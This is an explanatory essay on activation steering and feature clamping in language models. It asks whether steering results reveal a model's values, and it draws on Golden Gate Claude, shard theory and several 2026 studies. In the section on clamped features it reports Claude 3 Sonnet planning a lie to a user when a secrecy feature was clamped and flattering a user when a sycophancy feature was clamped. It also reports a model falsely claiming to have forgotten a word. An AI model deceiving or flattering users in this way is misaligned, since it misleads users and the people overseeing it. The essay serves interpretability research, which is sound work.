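# Steering with Topics, Styles and Entities as a Control for Claims That Steering Reveals a Model's Values

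## What steering is and what it has been taken to show

Steering changes what a neural network does by editing its internal activity while it runs, without retraining it or rewording its input. The researcher adds a chosen pattern of numbers partway through the network's calculation. This can make a language model finish the sentence "I hate you because" with a compliment instead of an insult.

Some of these shifts look like changes of motive. When an added pattern makes a model behave kindly, or head for a target it used to ignore, the researcher may seem to have found something the model cares about and strengthened it. The same operation can also steer a model toward bridges, weddings and foreign languages, and nobody thinks a language model has those as goals. How much a steering result can reveal about a model's values depends on what the two kinds of case have in common.

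### Editing a network while it runs

A neural network computes in layers, each working on the output of the one before. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input, and they stay fixed after training. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one position in the input, so it changes with the input. In a language model, each position holds a token, which is a word or part of a word. GPT-2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which was used in some early steering experiments, has 48 layers, and each activation has 1,600 numbers.

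These language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer reads these lists and adds its output to them. After the last layer, the list for the final token determines which token is likely to come next. Because the layers pass information along by addition, a researcher can also add numbers to the residual stream, and the later layers will process the sum as if an earlier layer had produced it. The model often still produces sensible text, which surprised the people who tried this on GPT-2-XL.

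The added list is called a steering direction, or steering vector. The word "direction" comes from geometry, where a list of 1,600 numbers is a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and adding the same list to any activation moves it the same way. One simple way to find a direction is to run the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, record the activations at some layer, and subtract one set from the other. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who did much of the early work, explains this with an invented network that has only two numbers at that layer. The numbers are 1 and 3 when a piece of cheese is in view and 0 and 2 when it isn't, so the direction for the cheese is 1 and 1. Steering strength is how large the added numbers are. Doubling every number moves the activation twice as far, and adding large enough numbers usually turns the output to nonsense.

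Subtraction requires the researcher to choose a concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions, called features. It is a second network, trained to reconstruct the first network's activations as a sum of a few features. Researchers label each feature according to what the inputs that activate it have in common. They can then clamp the feature, which means holding its activity at a chosen value whatever the input. In 2024, the AI company Anthropic clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the resulting chatbot, Golden Gate Claude, kept bringing up the bridge.

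With both methods, researchers name a direction based on the model's inputs. They call one the "love" direction because they computed it by subtracting the activity for the word "Hate" from the activity for the word "Love". They call a feature the bridge feature because texts about the bridge activate it. Neither method involves testing what the rest of the network does with the direction, which is mostly what the dispute about values is about.

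### Shard theory

The hope that steering might reach a network's motives owes much to shard theory. Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and Quintin Pope proposed the theory in 2022, at first as an account of people. CHAI's summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), describes human values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making" formed by reinforcement events. Each influence is called a shard. Suppose a friend's smile activates a person's reward centre. Learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke. After enough episodes, the person has a friendship shard, which makes similar decisions more likely in similar situations.

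In shard theory, a person or a trained network has many partial goals, and "contextually" means that the situation determines which of them influence behavior. Older arguments about AI risk tend to rest on the assumption that a system has one goal, which all its actions serve. Shard theory can explain, for example, why people care more readily about a friend who is in the room than about one who is far away. On this account, they learned to care mostly when friends were present.

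The account has three parts when applied to artificial networks. A trained network computes intermediate abstractions, such as whether a sentence is about cars. Influences on its decisions come to depend on those abstractions, so a network might learn to write more cheerfully whenever the car abstraction is active. All the influences active at a given moment jointly determine what the network does.

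This gave the shard theorists a reason to look inside trained networks and to expect interesting results from editing their activations. A network's goals are presumably stored in its weights, which steering doesn't change, while its activations represent its current situation. But if the network has many goals and the situation selects among them, the activations should also represent which goal is active, so changing them should let a different shard take over. A developer who could do this reliably might strengthen a model's helpful tendencies on demand, without retraining.

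The argument depends on three conditions. Training must already have built the circuitry for helpfulness, since adding a direction cannot create it. Some direction must engage that circuitry without wrecking the model's other abilities. The researcher must also find a pair of inputs whose activations differ mainly along that direction, which may be the hardest part. When Turner's group first steered GPT-2-XL, they conceded that they did not know whether their additions engaged any circuitry of this kind.

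It is also unclear what a shard would look like in a network. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, an experimental study of when a maze-solving network moves toward cheese, treats the mechanistic definition of shards as an open question. In *Team Shard*, MATS's description of a research group in its training programme, the mentors still want to put the theory on "firmer mathematical footing", and they credit it with helping lead to steering vectors. That is some evidence that the theory is a fruitful way of thinking, but weaker evidence that steering vectors act on shards, because a theory can lead people to a technique and still be wrong about why it works.

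### From a steered model to a model's values

The most direct claims concern a small policy network (a network that picks actions) that chooses moves in a maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) conclude that this network "pursues multiple, context-dependent goals". They "steered which goals the policy pursued" by changing one activation or by adding simple vectors. They don't hedge their claims about this network, but they say only that policy networks in general "may be well-understood as" pursuing several goals that depend on context.

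Turner, in his own write-up of part of the project, calls the added patterns "motivational vectors". In his analogy, someone records a woman's brain activity while she watches television at home and smells a donut, records it again without the smell, and subtracts the second recording from the first. Adding the difference to her brain activity later, when she is at work, makes her want to eat more donuts. In a footnote, he defines wanting X, for the maze network, as the presence of something that "contextually influences the policy to steer towards X". He finds this a reasonable description given his data, but says he could imagine changing his mind.

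Turner was unsure whether such additions could quickly remove or modify influences on a language model's decisions, such as a tendency to be nice. His confidence that they could started at 60 per cent, fell to 35, and rose to 65 in March 2023. After getting results from GPT-2-XL, the group suspected that steering could adjust a network's goals while it runs, but they allowed that it might only ever change style, in amusing and fairly unimportant ways.

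Taken apart, the reasoning from a steering result to a claim about values goes like this:

1. Adding direction D makes the model act in line with X.
2. Therefore D represents X.
3. Therefore D is part of what makes the model pursue X.

An experiment can settle the first claim once the researcher has defined what counts as acting in line with X. She compares how often the model acts that way with and without D.

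The claim that D represents X is less certain than the labels suggest. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes features that looked precise but turned out on closer inspection to be vague. One that researchers took to mean "God" might be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. A direction could also do little more than raise the probability of a few words. Still, many steering directions do seem to represent roughly what their names suggest, and we can grant this for the sake of argument.

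The final step is the one in question. Its conclusion, the motivational reading, is that D acts through a value component (a part of the network that makes it favour some outcomes over others) and does not merely bring a subject to mind. The donut analogy shows the difference. The two recordings differ in a smell. Adding the smell back might well make someone who loves donuts crave one, because she has an appetite for the smell to act on. Someone indifferent to donuts might just think about them all afternoon. Both would mention donuts more often, so an observer who counted mentions would get similar totals and could not tell which of them wanted one.

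### What a value component would have to do

Philosophers of mind have long faced a version of this problem, because beliefs and desires both change what people do. A widespread answer, the functionalist one, is that the two have different roles. A belief represents how things are, and a person can use it in pursuing any desire. Someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella if they want to stay dry, but leave it at home if they want to get wet. A desire represents how things are to be, and a person uses whatever beliefs they have to bring that about. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference with a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical, but if the basket doesn't match the list, the shopper has to change the basket, while the detective has to change his list.

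A similar difference separates a descriptive representation in a network, which encodes what something is, from an evaluative one, which encodes how much the model favours it. Their content could match word for word, so we would have to tell them apart by how the rest of the network uses the activity. A value component would have to do some things that a descriptive representation need not.

A representation of honesty could be just as active when a model reads an appeal to tell the truth as when it reads a manual on faking sincerity, since honesty is the topic of both. A component that valued honesty would favour honest outcomes, so it would tilt the model towards the honest option even when both options mention honesty equally often.

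It would also lead the model to reach the same outcome by different means. If the usual route is closed, a model that favours the outcome should take another route when it can work one out, even one that shares no vocabulary with X. We would have no reason to expect this from a direction that only makes certain words or moves more likely.

A model that values an outcome should also change its behaviour when circumstances change which actions promote that outcome. For example, a model could be steered with a bridge direction and given a scenario in which every mention of the bridge takes money from the bridge's repair fund. If the direction had made the model care about the state of the bridge, and the model understood the scenario, it should mention the bridge less. If the direction had only made the bridge salient, the scenario would give the model another occasion to mention it.

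A shard might show these marks only to some degree. By definition, a shard is active in some contexts and inactive in others, so a model that fails to find a new route in one unfamiliar situation could still have a shard. A habit-like shard might be quite inflexible even where it is active. The presence of these marks is therefore stronger evidence for a value component than their absence is against one.

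A shard theorist could object that the contrast is too sharp, because any motive must ultimately consist of parts that are not themselves motives, and one part of a cheese-seeking circuit presumably registers where the cheese is. In a loose sense, that part does belong to the motivation, but so do the camera of a cheese-seeking robot and the lamp that lights the room. Someone who claims that steering has revealed a value is making the stronger claim that some part of the network favours the outcome and that the added direction works through that part.

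Much therefore depends on how "shard" and "wants" are defined. If wanting X requires only a contextual influence that steers behaviour towards X, then a want is easy to infer from a successful steering experiment, and for a network that chooses moves in a maze the inference is nearly automatic. But by that definition, a direction that makes a chatbot steer conversations towards a bridge also counts as a want to talk about the bridge. If wanting requires the fuller pattern, then most of that pattern still has to be shown after steering succeeds.

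### The idea of a control

A control is a comparison case that gets the same treatment but lacks the factor the experimenter thinks is responsible for the result. For steering, the natural control is to run the same operation with a concept that nobody takes for one of the model's motives, such as a bridge, a wedding or a style of writing. The researcher finds the control direction by the same method, adds it at the same layer with comparable strength, and scores the results in the same way. If the wedding direction steers the model toward weddings as readily as the kindness direction steers it toward kindness, then successful steering alone does not show that kindness is one of the model's values. The kindness direction might still act through a value component, but to show this, a researcher would need to find an effect that the wedding direction does not produce.

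## How an added direction changes what a model writes

Steering a model towards weddings uses the same arithmetic as steering it towards kindness, because the arithmetic does not depend on what the direction represents. Clamping a feature is also a version of adding a direction.

### Adding a direction

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, in *Activation Addition*, got their directions for GPT-2-XL by subtraction, from one prompt with the desired property and one with its opposite:

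v = h₊ − h₋

Here h₊ is the activation for the first prompt, h₋ is the activation for the second, and v is the steering direction. When the model then runs on the prompt to be steered, the researcher replaces the activation h at the same layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength.

Turner and colleagues pad the shorter prompt so that the tokens line up, and they choose the layer and strength by trying many combinations. Strengths between 3 and 15 are typical. Adding h₊ alone works less well, presumably because h₊ also carries the first prompt's grammar, length and general subject, much of which the subtraction removes.

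Subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another also captures any unintended differences between the two prompts. Researchers therefore often average the activations over many prompts on each side and subtract one average from the other. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering is more reliable when the individual differences point in similar directions. That makes sense, since an average represents the individual differences poorly when they point in different directions.

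Turner's invented cheese network shows why adding a direction can work. At strength 1, the cheese direction turns 0 and 2 into 1 and 3, the same values the network computes when cheese is present. If the later layers receive only these two numbers, they will do the same thing as when cheese is present. At strength 5, the result is 5 and 7, which no maze would produce, so it is hard to predict what the later layers will do. In a real model the match is never exact, but a moderate addition can produce activations close enough to those the model has learned to process.

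### Clamping a feature

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and the largest had about 34 million features. The autoencoder first encodes the activation by computing how active each feature is:

fᵢ(h) = max(0, eᵢ·h + aᵢ)

The learned list eᵢ picks out feature i, and aᵢ is a learned constant. The dot means that we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. If the sum comes out negative, the feature counts as inactive. The autoencoder then decodes, which means it rebuilds the activation from the features:

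ĥ = b + f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is the direction for feature i, and b is a fixed list of numbers. A penalty on feature activity keeps the number of terms in the sum small, and in these three dictionaries fewer than 300 features were active per token on average. The training objective has no term for what the model goes on to write.

The rebuilt activation is only approximate. In the work of Templeton and colleagues it accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance, so up to 35 per cent was missing, and running the model on ĥ alone would change its behaviour before anyone touched a feature. The researcher therefore computes the reconstruction error, r = h − ĥ, and adds it back after the edit. To clamp feature j at the value c, she puts c in place of fⱼ(h), leaves every other feature alone, decodes, and adds r. Almost everything cancels, and what remains is

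h′ = h + (c − fⱼ(h))dⱼ

This is the addition formula with dⱼ as the direction and c − fⱼ(h) as the strength, so the strength depends on the text. Suppose the researcher clamps a bridge feature at a high value, such as 10. The edit is then largest on text unrelated to bridges, where the feature is inactive and the edit adds 10 units of the bridge direction. The edit changes nothing where the feature is already at 10 and subtracts 4 units where the feature is at 14.

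### From the edit to the next word

The effect is easiest to follow when the edit comes near the end of the network. A language model finishes with an output matrix, which holds one list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. Call the list for token w u_w. The token's score is u_w·h, and after the edit it becomes

u_w·(h + αv) = u_w·h + α(u_w·v)

Each token's score therefore changes by an amount that depends on the direction and the strength but not on the prompt. If the direction lines up with the list for "bridge", the score for "bridge" rises. This is an approximation, because the model rescales the activation to a standard size before computing the scores. The rescaling matters little at moderate strengths, but at very high strengths the added numbers are much larger than the original ones, so little information about the prompt remains after rescaling. This may be one reason why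 models steered too hard repeat themselves.

To get probabilities, the model raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose the text so far is "On Sunday we walked to the", only three words can come next, and the edit raises the score for "bridge" by 4.

| Next word | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
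|---|---|---|---|---|
| park | 3 | 70.5% | 3 | 24.5% |
| museum | 2 | 25.9% | 2 | 9.0% |
| bridge | 0 | 3.5% | 4 | 66.5% |

The edit multiplied the odds of "bridge" by e⁴, or about 55. It didn't change the other two scores, so "park" is still 2.7 times as likely as "museum". Both lost probability only because the probabilities have to add up to one. The edit raised only one score, but someone who saw just the finished sentences might say that the model used to prefer parks and now prefers bridges.

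When the edit is made at an earlier layer, the sum passes through more layers before it becomes scores. Each of these layers computes with the whole activation, without separating out the part the researcher added. Units that respond when a text mentions a bridge will therefore tend to respond to the edit. If the model has circuitry that retrieves facts about places mentioned in the text, that circuitry may add San Francisco, fog and red paint, so the scores of related words can rise even if the bridge direction doesn't raise them directly. Later tokens can also draw on the edited activations of earlier ones. The model thus processes its prompt roughly as if the prompt had mentioned the bridge. Turner and colleagues found that a wedding direction worked even when added at the first of GPT-2-XL's 48 layers, and worked best at the sixth, so an edit can pass through dozens of layers and still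 lead the model to write about the intended subject.

The model then picks a word, appends it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. Once "bridge" is in the text, even an unsteered model would be more likely to mention bridges again. If the mention adds another 1 to the score of "bridge" the next time the model chooses among the same three words, its probability rises from 66.5 to 84.4 per cent. The effect of weak steering also accumulates over repeated choices. An edit that raises the score by only 1 gives "bridge" a 9 per cent chance at each choice, but over ten such choices the chance of at least one "bridge" is 61 per cent, compared with 30 per cent without the edit. These figures leave out any reinforcement from the first mention.

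None of these steps requires a goal. The output matrix turns activations into scores, the later layers process whatever subject the activations represent, and each chosen word becomes part of the next input. The model could do all this without favouring any outcome that involves bridges. Templeton and colleagues, who found features for lying and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, similarly caution against reading too much into the existence of such features, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

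A researcher may not need examples of a simple behaviour to find a steering direction for it. In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) took a tool that translates activations into the words the model is likely to say, and ran it backwards to get steering directions from a few words. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, this worked well for writing everything in capitals or speaking in a weird manner, but it was unreliable for complex behaviours that a few words couldn't capture. This was an informal experiment on a laptop with a single model, so I consider it weak evidence, but it fits the idea that a direction pushes the model towards certain words and whatever goes with them.

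### Which directions work

If the direct effect on word scores mattered most, we should be able to predict from the output matrix which directions will steer. Billa (2026) tested this in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* using the logit lens, an existing technique that applies the output matrix to activations from the middle of the network, skipping the remaining layers. For each layer, he counted how often the highest-scoring word was the correct next word. For the prompt "Paris is the capital of", for example, the lens succeeds at a layer if "France" has the highest score there.

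He then built 24 pairs of concepts, such as Europe and Asia or metal and wood, with matched templates and equal numbers of examples. For each pair he subtracted average activations, added the difference at every layer in turn, and measured how much the probability of the target word rose. The lens's best score across layers predicted the largest rise, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91 on five models. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures put the concepts in the same order.)

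Billa's explanation is the sum from the last section written for the whole vocabulary:

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

The effect of adding a steering direction d depends on C(d), where C rescales an activation and applies the model's output matrix to give a score for each token in the vocabulary. If the target word scores high in C(d), steering should make it more likely. On Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the target word for metal and wood ranked first in C(d), and steering raised its probability by about 17 percentage points. The target word for Europe and Asia ranked third out of roughly 256,000 tokens, and its probability rose by about 20 points. The target word for even and odd numbers ranked below 10,000th, and steering raised its probability by less than one point, although the lens did fairly well on that pair.

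Part of the headline correlation comes from the many concepts that score near zero on both the lens and steering, which don't tell us much. When Billa dropped them, the correlation fell to about 0.5 on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, but stayed above 0.8 on the larger ones. His tests also cover only single next words, where we'd expect the output matrix to matter most. The prediction is still largely untested for styles that show only over several sentences.

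A model's activations can contain information about a concept that is of no use for steering. Simple classifiers could sort Gemma-2-2B's activations by concept with over 93 per cent accuracy at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. For sequences such as the days of the week, a small extra network could recover the next item for about nine prompts in ten at layer 5, but the item could not be recovered with the logit lens before layer 18. Billa concludes that subtraction fails when a concept is present in a form that doesn't yet line up with the output words. He suggests that sparse autoencoder features might work there, but didn't test this. Clamping a feature also just adds a direction, so any advantage would have to come from the autoencoder finding a better direction.

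The effect of an added direction can depend heavily on the layer. Billa computed a direction from 20 prompts whose answer was "Paris" and 20 whose answer was "London". Adding it at layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers changed nothing in the completions he shows. At layer 22, where the lens had begun to succeed, the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, put Big Ben in the 16th arrondissement. Asked where the British government is based, it answered Paris and added that the French government is based there too. Billa built the direction to separate two city names, and the extra details look like what any model would write after "Paris".

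A difference in measurement may explain why the middle-layer directions failed while Turner and colleagues succeeded at the sixth layer of 48. Billa measured the probability of one word, whereas Turner and colleagues counted any wedding-related word in a 40-token completion, which gives the later layers many chances to develop the subject. Billa also found that a direction for refusing requests was already effective in the middle layers of a small Llama model. The projection onto the vocabulary is a good guide to a direction's direct effect, but probably a worse one when more of the effect comes from processing in later layers.

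### One direction, several effects

So far we have assumed that changing a direction's strength only makes its effect larger or smaller. Researchers often justify this assumption with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in their activations. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) takes two versions of the hypothesis from a note by Chris Olah of Anthropic. In the first, a longer vector along the same direction represents more of the same concept, or more confidence that the concept is present. In the second, the sum of two directions represents both concepts together.

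Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, built a counterexample to each. He trained one direction that, when added at four different strengths, steers a language model for a different task at each strength without steering for the other three. One of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment. He also trained two directions that each steer for a different task, and whose sum steers for an unrelated third task.

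This sounds stranger than it is. Later layers contain units that stay silent until their input passes a threshold, and a few of them can pick out a narrow range of strengths. Take three such units and combine them like this, with s for the steering strength:

max(0, s − 1) − 2 max(0, s − 2) + max(0, s − 3)

The result is zero at strength 1, rises to 1 at strength 2, and is zero again from strength 3 onwards. Anything that depends on this combination switches on near strength 2 and off again as the steering gets stronger. Four such combinations, each active over a different range of strengths, could give one direction four effects. A network with thresholds could easily behave this way, though whether Hewitt's directions do is a separate question.

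Hewitt found these directions by gradient descent, gradually adjusting the numbers until the model produced the responses he wanted, with a penalty for straying too far from its usual output. A defender of the hypothesis could object that such a search finds artificial directions that the network doesn't normally use, whereas subtraction and sparse autoencoders find concepts that it does use.

Hewitt sees no reason to call the other directions more natural. He argues that an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is itself odd, and that directions found by gradient descent steer better while preserving the quality of the text. He thinks anyone who cares about the distinction should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples, though he allows that such a definition may exist.

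I think the burden of proof is more evenly shared than this suggests. Steering better doesn't make a direction more representative of what the network normally computes, because an optimiser will use any direction that works. Hewitt searched for directions with several effects, so finding them tells us little about how often ordinary directions have several effects. But the defender hasn't shown that subtraction avoids the problem, and testing a kindness direction at one strength doesn't show that it means kindness at other strengths.

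Hewitt acknowledges that adding directions still steers models, that simple classifiers still read concepts out of activations, and that networks still have a surprising amount of linear structure. Some directions may be entirely linear. He objects to relying on linearity as a general fact, and he recommends that researchers focus on strong evaluations of what an intervention does.

There is also some evidence that the directions a network uses in its own calculations have more consistent meanings. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied neurons, the individual units in a layer that each add a fixed direction to the residual stream in varying amounts. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron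 contributed two unrelated concepts at once. These results suggest that Hewitt's examples may be unusual compared with what the network does on its own, but they don't refute him, because his directions didn't have to be ones that a neuron produces.

### A correctness direction that favours wrong answers

The appeal to naturalness doesn't apply to a second result, because that result concerns a direction of the ordinary kind. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded Gemma-3-4B-PT's activations at the end of a correct and a wrong answer to each question, then averaged the differences. We would normally call this average a correctness direction. They added it while the model scored possible answers to questions from two test sets, one on social bias and one on safety.

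The direction raised whichever answer the model already gave more probability, correct or wrong, more than it raised the other answer. The researchers used the same direction with the same sign on all the questions.

Yu and colleagues explain this with "answer basins". An answer's basin is the set of all continuations that lead to that answer, and its mass is their total probability, or how likely the model is to give that answer. They propose that directions like this one track basin mass and do not separately track whether the answer is right. This is hard to explain on the simple additive picture, because the answers differ from question to question and no fixed list of words means "the more likely one". The later layers presumably use the added direction together with the question.

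How the researchers built the direction helps explain the reversal. They used only questions where the model already favoured the correct answer, so subtraction could not separate being correct from being likelier already. When they kept the same labels but used questions where the model favoured the wrong answer, the new directions pointed almost the opposite way in a two-dimensional projection.

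Another of their experiments supports the same reading. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which answer in each pair the model gave the higher probability. On a set of science exam questions, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B still chose the correct answer 78 per cent of the time. Choosing the answer with the highest average log-probability per token was correct 50 per cent of the time. Models tend to favour correct answers on these questions, so a probe for likelihood can be mistaken for a probe for correctness.

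The steering reversal comes from one small model, on multiple-choice questions and at low steering strengths, so it may not carry over to open-ended writing. Still, it suggests a problem with naming a direction after the labels used to build it. If this direction had been tested only on questions the model already answered correctly, it would have seemed to push the model towards the truth.

Another result casts doubt on the labels given to steering directions. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* broke down steering directions for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT into sparse autoencoder features. If a direction encodes its concept, the feature for that concept should be prominent in the breakdown. It was among the top 20 features at most 0.4 per cent of the time, which was no better than chance. This may be partly due to the autoencoder, since a concept needn't have a single matching feature,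 but the two main methods of finding a direction for a concept evidently produce different directions.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that many different directions at a given layer produce indistinguishable behaviour. This could happen if some part of the activation has no effect on the later layers, because a researcher could then change that part of the direction without changing the text. So even a complete record of a steered model's text would not show which of these directions, if any, the model uses without steering.

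## Golden Gate Claude and the appearance of wanting

A steered model's text can give a strong impression of what the model wants, even though it may not show which direction the model uses without steering. The best-known case is Golden Gate Claude, which Anthropic opened to the public for a day in May 2024. Anthropic's researchers performed the same operation on features for transit, programming errors, flattery and secrecy, and some of those results look much more worrying.

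### Finding the bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues had millions of features to choose from, so they searched by prompt. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short phrase and listed the features that were most active on one of its words, using labels written by a language model to get a quick idea of each feature. For the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the first feature listed was for that particular bridge, and the second was for the word "bridge" in several languages. The other three in the top five were for phrases containing "Golden Gate", for the word "Bridge" in the names of specific bridges, and for landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

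To check the first label, they collected about 1,000 examples of the feature's activity and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score how well each piece of text fitted the label, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (clean match). The feature's strongest activity was almost always on references to the bridge. It was also active, more weakly, on other San Francisco landmarks and on similar bridges and monuments elsewhere.

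The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to text about the bridge in many languages. The researchers took the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Korean, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. This feature had the highest average activity in every language they tested. It was also active on images of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. Many features are active on almost any image, so they discarded those that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. The bridge feature then ranked first for a picture of the bridge.

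This is strong evidence that the feature represents the bridge. The neighbouring directions in the dictionary also support this. The closest belong to features for places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, while those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, so the directions seem to be arranged by subject. But all of this evidence concerns what the feature responds to. If fondness for the bridge came up whenever the bridge did, none of these tests would distinguish a feature for the bridge from a feature for being fond of it.

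### A day with Golden Gate Claude

The researchers then clamped the feature at ten times its highest observed activity, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

That same week, Anthropic let anyone talk to a version of the model with this feature turned up. Anthropic stressed that it had not asked the model to play a part, added instructions to the prompt, or retrained the model. It did not say how strongly it had clamped the feature, so the public version may have differed from the one in the paper. The demonstration ended after 24 hours.

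When users asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When they asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. When they asked what it imagined it looked like, it usually described the bridge. In *Golden Gate Claude*, the software developer Simon Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, and the first suggestion was "Golden Gate", to suit the bird's orange colour and beautiful suspension cables. He also got a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels in which the cook wipes away any fog, pours the chocolate over the bridge, and lets it dry so that pedestrians can still walk along it.

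The examples fit love less well the closer we look, although we might say that a friend loved the bridge if she spent her money on it and put it in her stories and even in a recipe. In the love story, it is the car that feels longing, and a model can write about a lovesick car without sharing its feelings, just as a novelist can write about a murderer without sharing his. The pretzel recipe includes the bridge where it serves no purpose, and reads like a mixture of two texts, one about confectionery and one about a landmark.

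Golden Gate Claude's claim to be the bridge fits worst with the idea that steering made it want something. Someone who loves a bridge wants to see it or protect it, but doesn't think she is the bridge. The claim is easier to explain if the added direction works like information about whatever the text is discussing. When a question is about the model itself, the activations would then represent the model as a bridge.

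The toll is the most interesting example because spending $10 on the bridge instead of on lunch looks like a choice, although the money was imaginary. A person who had to mention the bridge in every answer would probably suggest the toll too, even if they didn't care about the bridge, because the toll is one of the few things that connect $10 with the Golden Gate Bridge.

A defender of the motivational reading could answer that clamping gave the model a cruder motive than love, perhaps a drive to talk about the bridge. Such a drive would produce the pelican and the pretzels as well as the toll. The examples can't rule this out, because a model with that drive would write the same thing in each of them as a model in which the bridge concept was merely active. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to make the model choose between mentioning the bridge and getting some other outcome.

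### The same operation on other features

Templeton and colleagues clamped many other features in the same model. The strengths below, where reported, are multiples of each feature's highest observed activity.

| Feature | Strength | What Claude 3 Sonnet did |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10× | Identified itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5× | Mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not |
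| Code error | large | Wrote an error message for correct code |
| Addition | active | Treated code that did not add as if it did |
| Sycophantic praise | 5× | Praised a user's boast extravagantly |
| Secrecy or discreetness | 5× | Planned to lie to the user |
| Hatred and slurs | 20× | Alternated between racist abuse and self-condemnation |

The two programming features show how easily an observer can mistake a change in what the model represents for a change in what it wants. The code error feature was active on a misspelt variable name in Python and on similar bugs in other programming languages, but not on typing errors in English prose. When the researchers clamped it at a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the result the code would have given without the bug. When they also added the symbol that marks the start of a new line of code, the model rewrote the code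 correctly. The researchers had suppressed a representation of errors, which made the model less likely to reproduce the bug, but an observer who saw only the corrected code might say they had given the model a desire for correct code.

The addition feature worked similarly. It was active on the name of a function that added numbers and on the name of a second function that only called the first. Clamping the feature on while the model processed other code made the model behave as if it had been asked to add, but nobody would say this shows that the model likes addition.

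Sycophancy and secrecy, by contrast, are plausible motives for a language model. When a user claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses", the model praised him extravagantly with the sycophantic praise feature clamped. With the secrecy feature clamped, the model used its scratchpad (a space to reason in before answering) to plan a lie and keep a secret from the user.

The evidence in the secrecy case has the same form as in the bridge case. In both, the researchers had a feature that was active on texts about a subject, and clamping it changed the model's behavior in ways the conversation didn't call for. Clamping the bridge feature made the model write about the bridge, and clamping the secrecy feature made it secretive. The texts for the secrecy feature share a subject, but they weren't all written by people with something to hide. One concerned companies that the law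 can secretly compel to act, and another suggested that someone could have helped a synagogue under a pseudonym.

The model's plan in the secrecy result doesn't by itself show that the model had a goal of concealment. Writing about secrets often includes plans to keep them, just as writing about the Golden Gate Bridge often mentions fog and tolls. A model that continues as if secrecy were the topic will tend to write such a plan whether or not any part of it favours concealment. The user is lied to in either case, but the distinction affects what we expect the model to do once the clamp is off.

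A feature's label reveals little about a model's motives, as one of the researchers' own comparisons shows. They asked the model to forget a word, which it cannot do, and by default it claimed to have complied. When they clamped a feature for openness and honesty, it answered accurately. When they clamped a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas at twice its maximum, it also revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. From the first result alone, we might have concluded that they had strengthened the model's honesty. But the second result means the confession could have come about in more than one way. Perhaps the word "forget" normally prompts a polite reply, and anything that draws attention to the problem disrupts it.

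Templeton and colleagues write that steering can modify a model's "demeanor, preferences, stated goals, and biases". "Stated goals" describes their results accurately, but "preferences" suggests more than single examples of steered text can support. They are more careful in interpreting the features that were active when they asked the model about itself, which included ones for robots, destructive AI, consciousness, entrapment and ghosts. They warn that these features don't imply malicious goals. A model may use a feature for harmful AI when it explains that its developers trained it to be harmless, or features for emotions when it says it has none.

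Templeton and colleagues also did not think the slurs meant that the model would say racist things in normal operation. They were more interested in when such features become active without intervention. This is hard to learn from clamping, because they tested the bridge and transit features in contexts where those features were inactive. They also acknowledge in their abstract that they lack rigorous methods for checking whether features faithfully capture the model's computations.

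### Asking the model about its thoughts

A person with a song stuck in her head can tell us that she doesn't like it. Perhaps a steered model could likewise tell us whether its interest in a subject is its own or an intrusion. One user asked Golden Gate Claude why it was obsessed with the bridge. It replied that it had no particular obsession, since it was an artificial intelligence, and then talked about the sight of the bridge and its iconic architecture. The denial sounds like what an AI assistant would say about any obsession, so it is weak evidence that the model had examined its own state.

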